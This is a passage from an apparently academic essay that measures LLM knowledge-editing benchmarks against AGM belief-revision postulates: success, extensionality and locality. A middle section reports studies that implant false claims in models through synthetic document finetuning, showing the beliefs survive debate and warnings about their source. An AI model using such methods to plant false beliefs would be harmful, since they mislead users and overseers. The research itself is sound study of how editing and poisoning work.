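Other papers check the model's top answer but use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct tokens as the answer proceeds. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole text and reads off its prediction at each position. Every prediction therefore follows the correct preceding tokens, even where the model would have written something else. Suppose the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the answer is Horacio Coppola, and each name is one token. If the edited model first predicts "Walter", that prediction is marked wrong, but the next one still follows "Horacio", so the model may well predict "Coppola". It would then get half marks, even though it would have named another man without teacher forcing.

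Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such help affects scores. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and tested each model only on the questions it got wrong before editing. They ran six editors on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, one edit at a time, and scored the results in two ways. The usual scoring gives the model the bare question, applies teacher forcing, stops at the length of the correct answer and counts the share of matching tokens. The realistic scoring puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it stops naturally and asks another language model whether the answer is right.

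Average efficacy on QAEdit fell from 95.6% under the usual scoring to 38.9% under realistic scoring. The 38.5% in the abstract is for Llama 2 alone. Efficacy fell similarly on the older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions in QAEdit cannot be the main cause.

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues varied the scoring one element at a time on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3. These are the efficacy scores with the bare question as the prompt:

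| Editor | Teacher forcing, token share | Free writing cut to answer length, token share | Free writing cut to answer length, judged | Free writing to a natural stop, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.202 |
| ROME | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.478 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.886 | 0.461 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.301 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.046 |

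FT-M fine-tunes the model on the edit, ROME and MEMIT calculate changes to the weights, and WISE and GRACE keep their edits in an added component.

In this table, the stopping rule affects the scores far more than teacher forcing, which the abstract singles out. Teacher forcing has a limited effect because the models in these experiments always wrote their most probable token. If such a model gets every token of the answer right under teacher forcing, its free writing must begin with the same answer, because each correct token leaves it with the same text from which to predict the next. Teacher forcing can therefore inflate the score only on answers that the model gets partly right. FT-M had no such answers, and its score did not fall without teacher forcing. Teacher forcing matters more when an instruction precedes the question. MEMIT then scored 0.907 with it and 0.786 without it.

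The larger loss comes from what the models write after the answer. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then repeated the name over and over. The repetition is bad writing, but hardly a failure to accept the new fact. Another model, asked who was the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, replied that Mary Kom is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. Cut off at the length of the target answer, this reply became "Mary Kom" and counted as correct, although the model had not asserted the new fact.

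The usual scoring greatly overstates how often editors satisfy the success postulate, while the realistic scoring probably understates it somewhat. Scoring freely written text is still better because that is what users read. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this scoring as a core metric, citing Yang and colleagues.

Efficacy also depends on when it is measured. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row and tested the final model, efficacy under realistic scoring averaged about 9%. In a smaller run with MEMIT, the model retained facts from the first batch of edits well at first, but gradually lost them as later batches arrived. These losses do not violate success, which requires p to be in K*p, immediately after the revision, but does not require p to be in (K*p)*q, after a further one. If q is compatible with K*p, vacuity requires p to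 stay. If q conflicts with K*p, the postulates may allow p to be dropped. Unrelated facts seldom conflict, so most of these losses look like violations of vacuity. Efficacy measured at the end of a long sequence therefore combines the initial success of edits with their later retention, so a test of success should measure efficacy after each edit.

### Does success require a deeply held belief?

A model can write the new fact when asked and still treat it as false elsewhere. Xie, Cao and colleagues, in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, use the term "superficial editing" for edits that score almost perfectly but leave the model prone to producing the old fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to measure how deep an edit goes.

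They wrote 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane) or invented news from just before or after the end of the model's training data. A description several paragraphs long gave each claim a world in which it was true. Slocum and colleagues then implanted the claims one at a time in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, using three methods:

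- a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the conversation), chosen as the most effective of 20 candidates
- AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT that restricts its changes to the weights so as to protect the model's other knowledge
- synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages

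The tests covered generality, robustness and internal representation. To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that required it to use the claim but never mentioned it. For example, the model had to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget after an edit that changed the usual oven temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F. To test robustness, they warned the model that it had just learned something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had it debate another model that argued against the claim for four turns. To test internal representation, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones, and checked whether the probes classified the implanted claim as true or false.

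AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest, and giving it many more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help. The finetuned models generally used the claims in their work and defended them in debate. Prompted models also used the claims, but often abandoned them under pressure. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022. When asked to find the error, the prompted model said that voters had rejected the amendment, while the finetuned model repeated that it had passed.

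Extra reasoning barely weakened the finetuned beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and let it use up to 1,200 tokens to question them. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Finetuning did not always succeed, and most of its failures involved egregious claims. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A stricter probe, trained on implanted claims as well as ordinary facts, identified most of the implanted claims as false. It missed all the invented events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated just before.

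These results do not directly contradict AlphaEdit's high efficacy scores. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) reports efficacy on ZsRE of 88.0% and 92.9% for two small Llama 3.2 models, but ZsRE edits are short facts. AlphaEdit links a subject to an object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single sentences. Sentences without enough context did not link up into one story, and longer ones blurred the representation that AlphaEdit edits. Their study is good evidence that AlphaEdit cannot implant a detailed narrative, but weaker evidence about a fact like where Mira works. In the scoring, a judge decided only whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers discarded ambiguous replies, in which the model may have accepted neither.

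Success in the AGM sense does not require this kind of depth. Generality falls under closure, since it concerns what follows from the new belief together with the old ones. The postulates constrain what an agent believes but leave open how it stores those beliefs, so they set no requirement on internal representation. The probes are also ambiguous as evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe may pick up side effects of the training, such as the many words for surprise in the synthetic documents, and that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief.

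Robustness is harder to relate to the success postulate because only some challenges carry new information. Suppose the opponent in a debate simply asserts ¬p and the model revises by it. Success then requires (K*p)*¬p to contain ¬p, so by consistency it cannot contain p. An ideal AGM agent would therefore drop the implanted fact at once and fail the debate test. The warning that the model has just learned something false is also new information, and it was true in these experiments. A model that ignores the warning is resisting revision, which the success postulate does not require.

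Valid reasoning from the model's own beliefs, by contrast, cannot overturn p if K*p is closed and consistent, because K*p already contains everything that follows from it, and ¬p is not in it. If a model does reason its way to rejecting a new fact, then either it made a mistake, the edit left beliefs in place that contradict the fact, or the model never accepted the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that a model told to pretend a claim was true did well on ordinary questions about it but badly once they told it to scrutinize its reasoning. An efficacy test would have counted its first answers as belief, although the model was only pretending.

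So success requires the model to believe the new fact, though not to hold that belief against every attack, and one answer to one prompt is weak evidence of belief. A better test would repeat the question with an instruction to answer sincerely and no hint that anything is wrong. Adding evidence against the fact would turn it into a test of a second revision. A newer method shows why these tests should be kept separate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that agree with whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs still gave way to push-back over several turns, which a user who wants to be able to correct the model may prefer.

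### Should an editor accept every new fact?

Many belief revision theorists reject the success postulate, which we have so far treated as the right standard, because it never lets an agent refuse new information.

Hase and colleagues find two conflicting aims in editing research. Developers want to be able to correct any belief, so an editor should work even on the hardest cases, and they might stress-test it by trying to convince a model that the moon is made of cheese. But a chatbot that talks to untrustworthy users should doubt some of what they tell it. Editing evaluations do not distinguish requests that the model should accept from requests that it should refuse, and the datasets do not record where a requested fact came from. For example, an editor scores a point if the model believes "The Space Needle is in London," although the request includes no source or supporting evidence.

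I think the success postulate is defensible despite this objection when a developer runs the editor. The developer has already decided that the fact belongs in the model, and a tool that overrode that decision would be worse. The objection is stronger when requests come straight from users or an automatic news feed, because nobody has checked the fact before the edit.

Training offers little protection in those cases. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that it was there to make a language model believe something false. Belief fell only for the egregious claims. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference, so the models took almost no account of how reliable a source was. Success was more likely when the unedited model found the claim plausible, measured by the probability it gave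 to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. In most of their tests, this plausibility explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims.

Credibility-limited revision allows an agent to refuse new information. In its simplest form, every sentence is either credible or not, and the agent ignores those that are not, which *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes as "sacrificing Success for Consistency". *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) replaces success with relative success, which requires that either p ∈ K∘p or K∘p = K, where K∘p is the result of revising K by p. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) describes a version in which a sentence is credible if it is true in at least one credible world, and the credible worlds include every world that fits the agent's current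 beliefs. The agent therefore never refuses an edit that is compatible with its beliefs, and if it accepts a sentence, it would also accept any weaker one.

Under this theory, an efficacy of 100% would mean that the editor never refused a fact. That is ideal if every fact in the test was credible and a fault if some were not, but we cannot tell which from the score alone. Suppose 80 of 100 requested facts are credible. The right efficacy is 80%, but an editor could also reach 80% by accepting only 60 of the credible facts and all 20 of the others. A benchmark would have to label each request as one to accept or one to refuse, and report the two groups separately. The half-credible facts of Garapa and colleagues complicate the labels, since an editor that handled them all correctly would have an efficacy of zero on them.

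Relative success also changes what counts as a failed edit. An editor that leaves the model unchanged always satisfies it, even if its efficacy is zero. An edit violates relative success only when the model does not accept the new fact but some other belief changes. Efficacy scores an edit as zero whenever the model does not accept the new fact, whether or not other beliefs change.

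## Does paraphrase generalization test extensionality?

Paraphrase generalization mostly does not test extensionality. To measure paraphrase generalization, a researcher edits a model once and then rewords the question. Extensionality is about rewording the edit, and requires K*p = K*q whenever p and q are logically equivalent. To test that directly, a researcher would have to edit one copy of a model with p and another with q, then compare their answers on the same probe set.

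### What a reworded question tests

Let p be the edit sentence and q a logically equivalent rewording. Success and closure are enough to put q into K*p:

1. By success, K*p contains p.
2. Because p and q are equivalent, p ↔ q is a tautology, and every belief set contains all the tautologies.
3. Together, p and p ↔ q imply q, so by closure K*p contains q.

The proof does not use extensionality. A model that gives the new fact on the edit prompt but not on an equivalent rewording violates closure. A perfect paraphrase score shows only that the editor satisfied closure for the rewordings tested.

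A failed paraphrase can also count against extensionality, but only in combination with a second edit. If K*p lacks q, a paraphrase of p, but an edit made with q would succeed, then K*q contains q and so differs from K*p. GRACE, the lookup-table editor that Fang and colleagues tested, had near-perfect efficacy but failed almost every paraphrase. Its efficacy would probably be just as high if the rewordings were used as edit prompts. In that case, nearly every pair of edits that differed only in wording would produce two models with different answers. However, an editor can have a perfect paraphrase score and still violate extensionality.

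### Two counterexamples

In the conflicting version of the Mira example, the model starts out believing that she works in Lyon. Let p be "Mira works in Turin" and q be "Turin is one of the places where Mira works". Suppose that an editor, given p, removes the belief that Mira works in Lyon and anything that depended on it, and keeps the other four starting sentences. Given q, it does the same, except that it also removes the belief that Osman works in Porto.

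After either edit, the model accepts p, q and every other rewording, so paraphrase generalization is 100%. Each result also satisfies the other five basic postulates, which do not protect the belief about Osman when the edit conflicts with what the model already believes. But the model still believes that Osman works in Porto after one edit and not after the other, which violates extensionality. Adding more paraphrase questions would not reveal this. A locality question about Osman would reveal the loss only if the benchmark worded the edit as q, and even then it would not show that the wording caused the loss.

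An editor that rewrites every request in a standard form before storing it can satisfy extensionality for p and q and still have a paraphrase generalization of 0%. Suppose it stores both as the same table entry, which pairs the prompt "Mira works in" with the answer "Turin", and the model uses the entry only when a prompt matches it exactly. The two edits produce identical models, but the model still answers "Lyon" when someone asks in which city Mira works. The edit with p therefore violates closure, and the edit with q violates success because the model does not accept the sentence that the user supplied.

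### Reversing the edit

Few published experiments compare two models that received the same fact in different forms. Most of these use different languages for the edit or add a reversed version of it, so there is little evidence about plain rewordings within English.

If p and q are equivalent, then p ∧ q is equivalent to p, so extensionality implies that K*(p ∧ q) = K*p. Editing in two equivalent forms of a fact together should therefore have the same effect as editing in either one alone, which makes more of these experiments usable.

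Reversed sentences are the best-documented case. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built the BAKE benchmark to test edited models for it. One edit makes Paris the capital of England, and the reversed question is "What is the capital of England?" They kept only edits for which the model gave the old answer to the reversed question before editing, so an unedited model scores zero.

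On Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 98.5% in the direction of the edit, 0.9% on reversed questions, and 30.2% on reversed questions that asked for a yes or no. IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact into the prompt with worked examples, scored 51.8% on reversed questions and 76.8% on the yes-or-no version. Most of the other editors either left the probability of the desired answer unchanged or lowered it.

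These experiments make one edit and reverse the question, so they are an unusual kind of paraphrase test, and a model's failures on them count first against closure. Yes-or-no questions are fairer here than open ones. After the edit, the model has to accept that Paris is the capital of England, but it could still believe that London is too if it gave up the belief that a country has only one capital. "London" would then be a permissible answer to the open question. Xu and colleagues ask open questions only when the reversed relation has a unique answer, and otherwise ask only yes-or-no questions. For example, *The Trial* has one author, but "Kafka has written" has many correct endings.

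Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, come closer to comparing two edits. Diffusion language models fill in hidden words in any order and can use the words on both sides of a gap. Guo and colleagues edited BAKE facts into two such models, either in the forward direction alone or in both directions, and asked the reversed questions:

| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
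|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |

If the forward and reversed sentences are equivalent, extensionality requires that editing with the forward sentence alone give the same result as editing with both. But the forward edit alone did not help with reversed questions, and adding the reversed sentence lowered LLaDA-8B's score on ordinary rewordings from 73.0% to 65.5%.

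Guo and colleagues trace the problem to how these models look up facts. The first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever entity is visible, and the next few layers use that mixture as the lookup key. The key therefore changes with the question's wording and direction, but an edit fitted to one sentence attaches the new fact to only one key. On average, a reversed question activated about 8% of the change made by a forward edit, and 56% once the edit included the reversed sentence. When Guo and colleagues fitted each edit to a whole family of partly hidden versions of the sentence, in both directions, the scores on reversed questions rose to 63.2% and 83.6%. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) likewise looks for the cause of inconsistent edits in how a model represents relations.

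### Changing the language of the edit

Most research on editing across languages edits in one language and asks in another, which again varies the question. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, also varied the edit. They prepared 1,010 edits on subjects such as Chinese history and literature, each in a Chinese and an English version. They then made 1,000 edits at once in Chinese, in English or in both, and tested each resulting model in both languages. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama 3:

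| Language of the edits | Efficacy, Chinese prompts | Efficacy, English prompts | Locality, Chinese prompts | Locality, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% | 65.2% | 92.1% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% | 63.4% | 88.9% |

A single prompt can contribute no more than its own share to the gap between two averages, so the model with Chinese edits and the model with English edits must have behaved differently on at least 55% of the English edit prompts and at least 23% of the unrelated Chinese prompts. The difference on unrelated prompts resembles the invented editor that forgot about Osman, because no rewording of the edit question could reveal it. The gap in locality on Chinese prompts was larger on Mistral-7B, at 12% after Chinese edits and 55% after English ones.

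MEMIT's edits may have hardly carried over from one language to the other. Its cross-language scores of 44.4% and 19.6% may overstate the transfer, because the metric gives credit for each matching token. PMET, a related editor, scored 42% to 43% on the Chinese prompts and about 20% on the English ones, whichever language the edits were in, and an unedited model would probably score about the same. Editing in both languages rather than in Chinese alone raised MEMIT's efficacy on English prompts from 19.6% to 72.7%, so MEMIT in effect handled each fact and its translation as two separate facts.

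Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes from Chinese and English edits and found them nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03 to 0.04. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared, for each fact, the change an English edit makes to a layer of the model with the change an edit in German, Hindi, Urdu or Chinese would need to make there. They split the second change into a part parallel to the English change and a part perpendicular to it. With ROME on Llama 3.1, the perpendicular part was 0.88 to 0.97 times as long as the entire English change. It was still about 0.8 times as long when they chose the best layer for each fact.

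But extensionality restricts only beliefs, and different weights are weak evidence of different beliefs. Verma and colleagues also compared behaviour, and found that for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, an edit in the test language raised the probability of the new answer more than an English edit did. The size of this advantage correlated only weakly with the mismatch in the weights, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22.

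Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited the same 700 facts separately in 12 languages. With MEMIT on Llama 3.1, the average of efficacy, paraphrase generalization, locality and portability ranged from 54.8% for Thai to 70.4% for English. But they tested each model in the language of its edits, and a model that is weak in Thai will do badly on Thai questions after any edit. The spread is therefore weaker evidence about extensionality than the results of Hu and colleagues. The ranking also depends on the model, since Chinese scored highest on Qwen2.5, at 72.1%.

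### Are the paraphrases equivalent?

The proof from success and closure works only if p and q are logically equivalent, and many benchmark paraphrases are not. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* speaks of "semantically equivalent variations of the edited query". *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) has a language model write the rewordings and instructs it to ask for "the exact same fact". In practice the meaning often drifts:

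- BAKE rewords "Paris is the capital of" as a question about which country has Paris as its political center. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but its government sits in The Hague.
- *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) treats "Tim Cook, who works for" and "Tim Cook, who is employed by" as paraphrases, but a volunteer works for a charity that does not employ her.
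- Hu and colleagues told the model that generated their data to keep the meaning the same, yet their own example turns the main economic form of medieval Europe into its main mode of production.

If a rewording of p differs in meaning from p, K*p need not contain it. "Paris is the capital of England" implies that Paris is England's political centre only if the agent also believes that capitals are political centres, and a revision might give up that belief. A model that fails a question about England's political centre may therefore not have violated any postulate. For the same reason, an editor that responds differently to "works for" and "is employed by" does not necessarily violate extensionality.

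Even a faithful paraphrase is not logically equivalent to the original in the narrowest sense. In truth-functional logic, "Mira works in Turin" and "Turin is one of the places where Mira works" are unrelated sentences, because equivalence depends only on words like "and", "or" and "not". Pairs such as p and ¬¬p are equivalent on any reading, but an edit written as a subject, a relation and an object cannot express negation.

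AGM allows a stronger consequence operator, so a tester can add rules of meaning that connect a relation with its reverse, or a sentence with its translation. Those rules must hold whatever the facts are. "Mira works in Turin" and "Mira works in the capital of Piedmont" are equivalent only because Turin is the capital of Piedmont. Someone who is sure that Mira works in Lyon could accept the second sentence by giving up the belief that Turin is the capital. Extensionality therefore does not require edits based on these two sentences to have the same result.

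### Should wording ever matter?

Some belief revision theorists think a change of belief may depend on how sentences are written as well as what they mean. Their argument is mainly about the beliefs an agent already has. They represent these with a belief base, a set of sentences the agent holds independently and from which its other beliefs follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the proposal and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

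Similarly, two language models that give the same answer to every question could respond differently to the same edit because they store the facts differently. This would not violate extensionality, which holds the starting point fixed and varies only the new sentence. A tester should therefore edit two copies of one model rather than two different models that give the same answers.

Using belief bases doesn't justify an editor's sensitivity to the wording of the edit either. Rocha and Wassermann (2026) report in *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere*, their survey of contraction postulates, that theorists have kept extensionality for belief bases and added a stronger version, uniformity. Uniformity says that if exactly the same subsets of the base imply two sentences, then removing either sentence must have the same result. They note that this limits the influence of the input's wording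 but not of the base's structure.

Wording can still affect later revisions. Suppose one agent stores "Mira works in Turin and Osman works in Porto" as a single basic belief, and another stores the two halves separately. At first, they believe the same things. If both later learn that Mira does not work in Turin, the first agent has to drop its single belief and so no longer believes that Osman works in Porto, while the second still does.

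Rocha and Wassermann also describe a compromise in which some theorists close a belief base under a weaker consequence operator that draws only certain simple conclusions. They then ask for independence from wording only between statements that are equivalent under that operator. A benchmark for editors could similarly list the kinds of rewording that must make no difference, such as reversals and translations. This would be more realistic than full extensionality, which also covers equivalences too complicated for any person or model to detect. Using only pairs that the unedited model already treats as equivalent would be fairer still.

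A harder objection is that equivalent sentences can suggest different things. "Turin is one of the places where Mira works" suggests, without entailing, that she works in more than one. A sensible listener might therefore keep the belief that she works in Lyon and give up the one-city rule, whereas "Mira works in Turin" would lead the same listener to give up Lyon. Extensionality forbids this difference unless the suggestion counts as part of what the listener learned, in which case the two inputs are no longer equivalent. Hyperintensional logics, which can distinguish logically equivalent sentences, also avoid this problem. According to the encyclopedia, models built on them are closer to reasoning in natural language than belief bases are.

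None of this justifies an editor whose results depend on the language of a plain factual correction. A translation of "Mira works in Turin" suggests nothing more than the original does. A developer who corrects a fact in English wants it corrected for Chinese readers too, and Verma and colleagues warn that a safety-related correction could likewise have no effect in other languages.

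## Does locality test inclusion and vacuity?

Locality tests inclusion and vacuity only if the edit is compatible with what the model already accepts. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* calls this "mild" revision, and calls it "severe" if the edit conflicts with what the model accepts. Most benchmark edits replace the model's answer with a different one, so they are usually severe, and on severe edits locality measures a property that no AGM postulate requires.

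### Compatible edits

When K does not contain ¬p, inclusion and vacuity together require K*p = K+p. Every old belief stays, and a new belief is added only if it follows from K and p. A sentence r follows from K and p exactly when K already contains "if p, then r". If r has nothing to do with p, the only reason to believe that conditional is a prior belief in r. The model should therefore accept r after the edit if and only if it accepted r before. Locality checks this on a sample of unrelated prompts.

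In the compatible version of the Mira example, K′ contains nothing about where she works. Suppose that after the edit the model answers "Turin" when asked where Osman works. The edit has removed the belief that he works in Porto, which violates vacuity, and added the belief that he works in Turin, which violates inclusion. K′+p can't contain the added belief, because it is consistent and already contains the beliefs that Osman works in Porto and that nobody works in two cities.

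Other changes violate only one postulate. If the model stops answering questions about Osman, it violates vacuity. If K′ contains nothing about a third person, Ines, and the edited model places her in Turin too, it violates inclusion, since nothing in K′ or p supports the new belief. A locality score counts all three cases as the same failure. To tell them apart, a tester has to record the model's answers both before and after the edit.

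Only the definition of locality that compares the edited model with the original one tests the postulates in this way. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* calls the more common metrics "GT-based" because they rely on a listed correct answer (the ground truth). In the ZsRE version, switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect the score, and switching from a wrong answer to the right one raises it.

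UltraEdit, an editor that shifts a model's weights directly, appears to improve the model's other knowledge under one definition of locality and damage it under the other. Liu and colleagues used it to make 19,086 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, and the share of unrelated questions answered correctly rose from 32.1% to 50.3%. The answers to at least 18% of the questions must therefore have changed. Fang and colleagues, who compare outputs before and after editing, measured a locality of only 0.54 for UltraEdit on Llama 3 after 1,000 edits.

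For a compatible edit, AGM supports the stricter definition, because even a true belief violates inclusion if it does not follow from the old beliefs and the new fact. Some of UltraEdit's gain may come merely from the model learning the short answer style that the benchmark expects. A tester could check this by asking the same questions in another format.

CounterFact's test is narrower still. Suppose an edit changes Leonardo Balada's workplace from Pittsburgh to Paris, and the model then places Carlo Rovelli in Lisbon. The edit still passes if the model ranks Pittsburgh above Paris for Rovelli. The test detects the new object spreading to other subjects, which is a common fault, but it misses most other losses. Unedited models also fail on some prompts, with Llama 3 scoring 89.8% before any edits.

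An editor that does nothing has perfect locality under the before-and-after definition. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) therefore disregards locality scores from editors whose edits rarely succeed. Vacuity doesn't need this correction because K+p contains p, so an editor that ignores a new, compatible fact violates vacuity as well as success.

Compatible edits are rare in practice. The top-token rule and likelihood comparison almost always count a model as having an opinion, and a new answer conflicts with the old one whenever the relation allows only one object. The main exceptions are facts the model already accepts, where nothing should change, and relations that allow several objects.

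### Conflicting edits and full meet revision

When K contains ¬p, vacuity does not apply, and inclusion rules nothing out because K+p is the whole language. Inclusion and vacuity therefore allow the edited model in the original Mira example to forget that Osman works in Porto, or even to believe that he does not. *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) gives an example with this structure, in which an agent believes two unrelated sentences, a and b, and nothing else of substance. At least one operation that satisfies all eight AGM postulates makes the agent believe ¬b when it learns ¬a.

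Full meet revision is the extreme case of forgetting. It gives K*p = K+p when p is compatible with K, and K*p = Cn({p}) when p conflicts with K. After the conflicting Mira edit, the agent believes only that Mira works in Turin and what follows from that. It no longer believes that Turin is in Italy, that a person works in one city, or that Osman works in Porto.

We can use possible worlds to prove that full meet revision satisfies all eight postulates. A possible world makes every sentence of the language true or false, without contradiction. Let [K] be the set of worlds in which everything in K is true, and [p] the set in which p is true. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, so the fewer worlds it considers possible, the more it believes. Expansion by p keeps only the worlds in both [K] and [p], written [K] ∩ [p].

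Let S(p) be the worlds that the agent considers possible after a full meet revision by p. If [K] and [p] share any worlds, S(p) = [K] ∩ [p]. If they share none, S(p) = [p]. The postulates follow:

- Closure: if some sentences are true in every world of S(p), so is anything that follows from them.
- Success: p is true throughout S(p), because S(p) is always part of [p].
- Inclusion: S(p) contains every world in [K] ∩ [p], so the agent believes nothing that K+p lacks.
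- Vacuity: if ¬p is not in K, then p is true in some world of [K]. S(p) is therefore [K] ∩ [p], and K*p equals K+p.
- Consistency: if p is consistent, [p] contains at least one world, and so does S(p).
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so they give the same S(p).
- Superexpansion and subexpansion: if q is false throughout S(p), then (K*p)+q is the whole language and superexpansion holds trivially, while subexpansion does not apply. Otherwise both hold if S(p∧q) = S(p) ∩ [q]. When S(p) is [K] ∩ [p], some world of [K] makes both p and q true, so S(p∧q) is [K] ∩ [p] ∩ [q]. When S(p) is [p], no world of [K] makes p true, so none makes p∧q true, and S(p∧q) is [p] ∩ [q]. Each result equals S(p) ∩ [q].

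Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved that, in a language with finitely many basic sentences, an operation satisfies the AGM postulates exactly when it works by ranking worlds (recounted in Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021, *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*). Each belief set K has a ranking with the worlds of [K] at the top, and revision by p selects the highest-ranked worlds in which p is true. Full meet revision qualifies with only two ranks, one for [K] and one for all other worlds, because the postulates do not require finer distinctions.

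AGM has a postulate against needless loss, but it applies to contraction. Recovery, K ⊆ (K÷p)+p, requires that removing a sentence and then adding it back restore every old belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most debated AGM postulate. It does not help here because, by the Levi identity, revision by p removes ¬p and then adds p. In the Mira example, full meet contraction by ¬p gives up the belief that Osman works in Porto but keeps "Osman works in Porto or Mira works in Turin". Adding ¬p back would restore the belief about Porto. Revision adds p instead, which makes the disjunction true wherever Osman works.

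A full meet editor would have perfect locality on compatible edits. On conflicting edits, its locality would be close to zero if the score compares answers before and after the edit. It would then score about 10% on a benchmark where 90% of the edits conflict, although it never violates a postulate. On CounterFact it would probably score about 50%, because a model with no view about Rovelli would prefer Pittsburgh to Paris about half the time. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the locality of PRUNE and RECT, like that of MEMIT, fell to about 50% on CounterFact and almost zero on ZsRE. All three editors had also lost the new facts, so they were not full meet editors.

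Locality is still a sensible requirement for conflicting edits, since an edit to Mira's job should not change the model's answers about geography. Aravanis and colleagues describe minimal change as a guiding idea behind the AGM postulates, but the postulates do not specify how to measure the size of a change. Rocha and Wassermann report that belief revision theorists accept the principle but do not agree on a measure of it.

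### Parikh's relevance criterion

In *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, Parikh (1999) proposes an addition to AGM that comes close to locality. He objects to full meet revision, which he calls "the trivial update", because it discards information unconnected with the conflict. He writes that if he turns out to be wrong about where his children are, this should not affect his beliefs about an election in India.

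Parikh makes the idea precise by dividing up the language. Its atoms are the basic sentences from which "not", "and" and "or" build the others. A belief set K splits if we can sort the atoms into two groups and write K = Cn({x, y}), where x uses atoms only from one group and y only from the other. Suppose the new sentence p uses only atoms from x's group. Parikh's axiom P then requires

K*p = (Cn({x}) *′ p) + y

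where *′ is a revision operation for the language of x's group. The agent revises its beliefs about x's subject and then adds y back unchanged. If p is consistent, this protects beliefs about y's subject from both loss and unsupported gain, so axiom P does for conflicting edits what inclusion and vacuity do for compatible ones.

Whether two subjects are separate depends on what the agent believes. Parikh imagines believing only that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful. Finding out that Susan is not beautiful should not change his belief about Barbara. But if he had believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, he might have to reconsider Barbara's wealth. Editing benchmarks usually apply the same preset list of unrelated prompts to every model. A changed answer may then be reasonable for a model that connects the edited fact to the one in the prompt.

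Full meet revision violates axiom P. If K = Cn({a, b}) and the agent learns ¬b, full meet revision leaves only Cn({¬b}), but axiom P requires the agent to keep a.

Parikh proved that at least one revision operation satisfies axiom P along with the six basic postulates. His operation uses the finest splitting of K, which he showed to be unique. When p conflicts with K, the operation discards the beliefs in every group containing an atom needed to express p, adds p, and keeps the rest. Parikh's proof covers languages with finitely many atoms, and Kourousias and Makinson, in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, extend the splitting theorem to languages with infinitely many.

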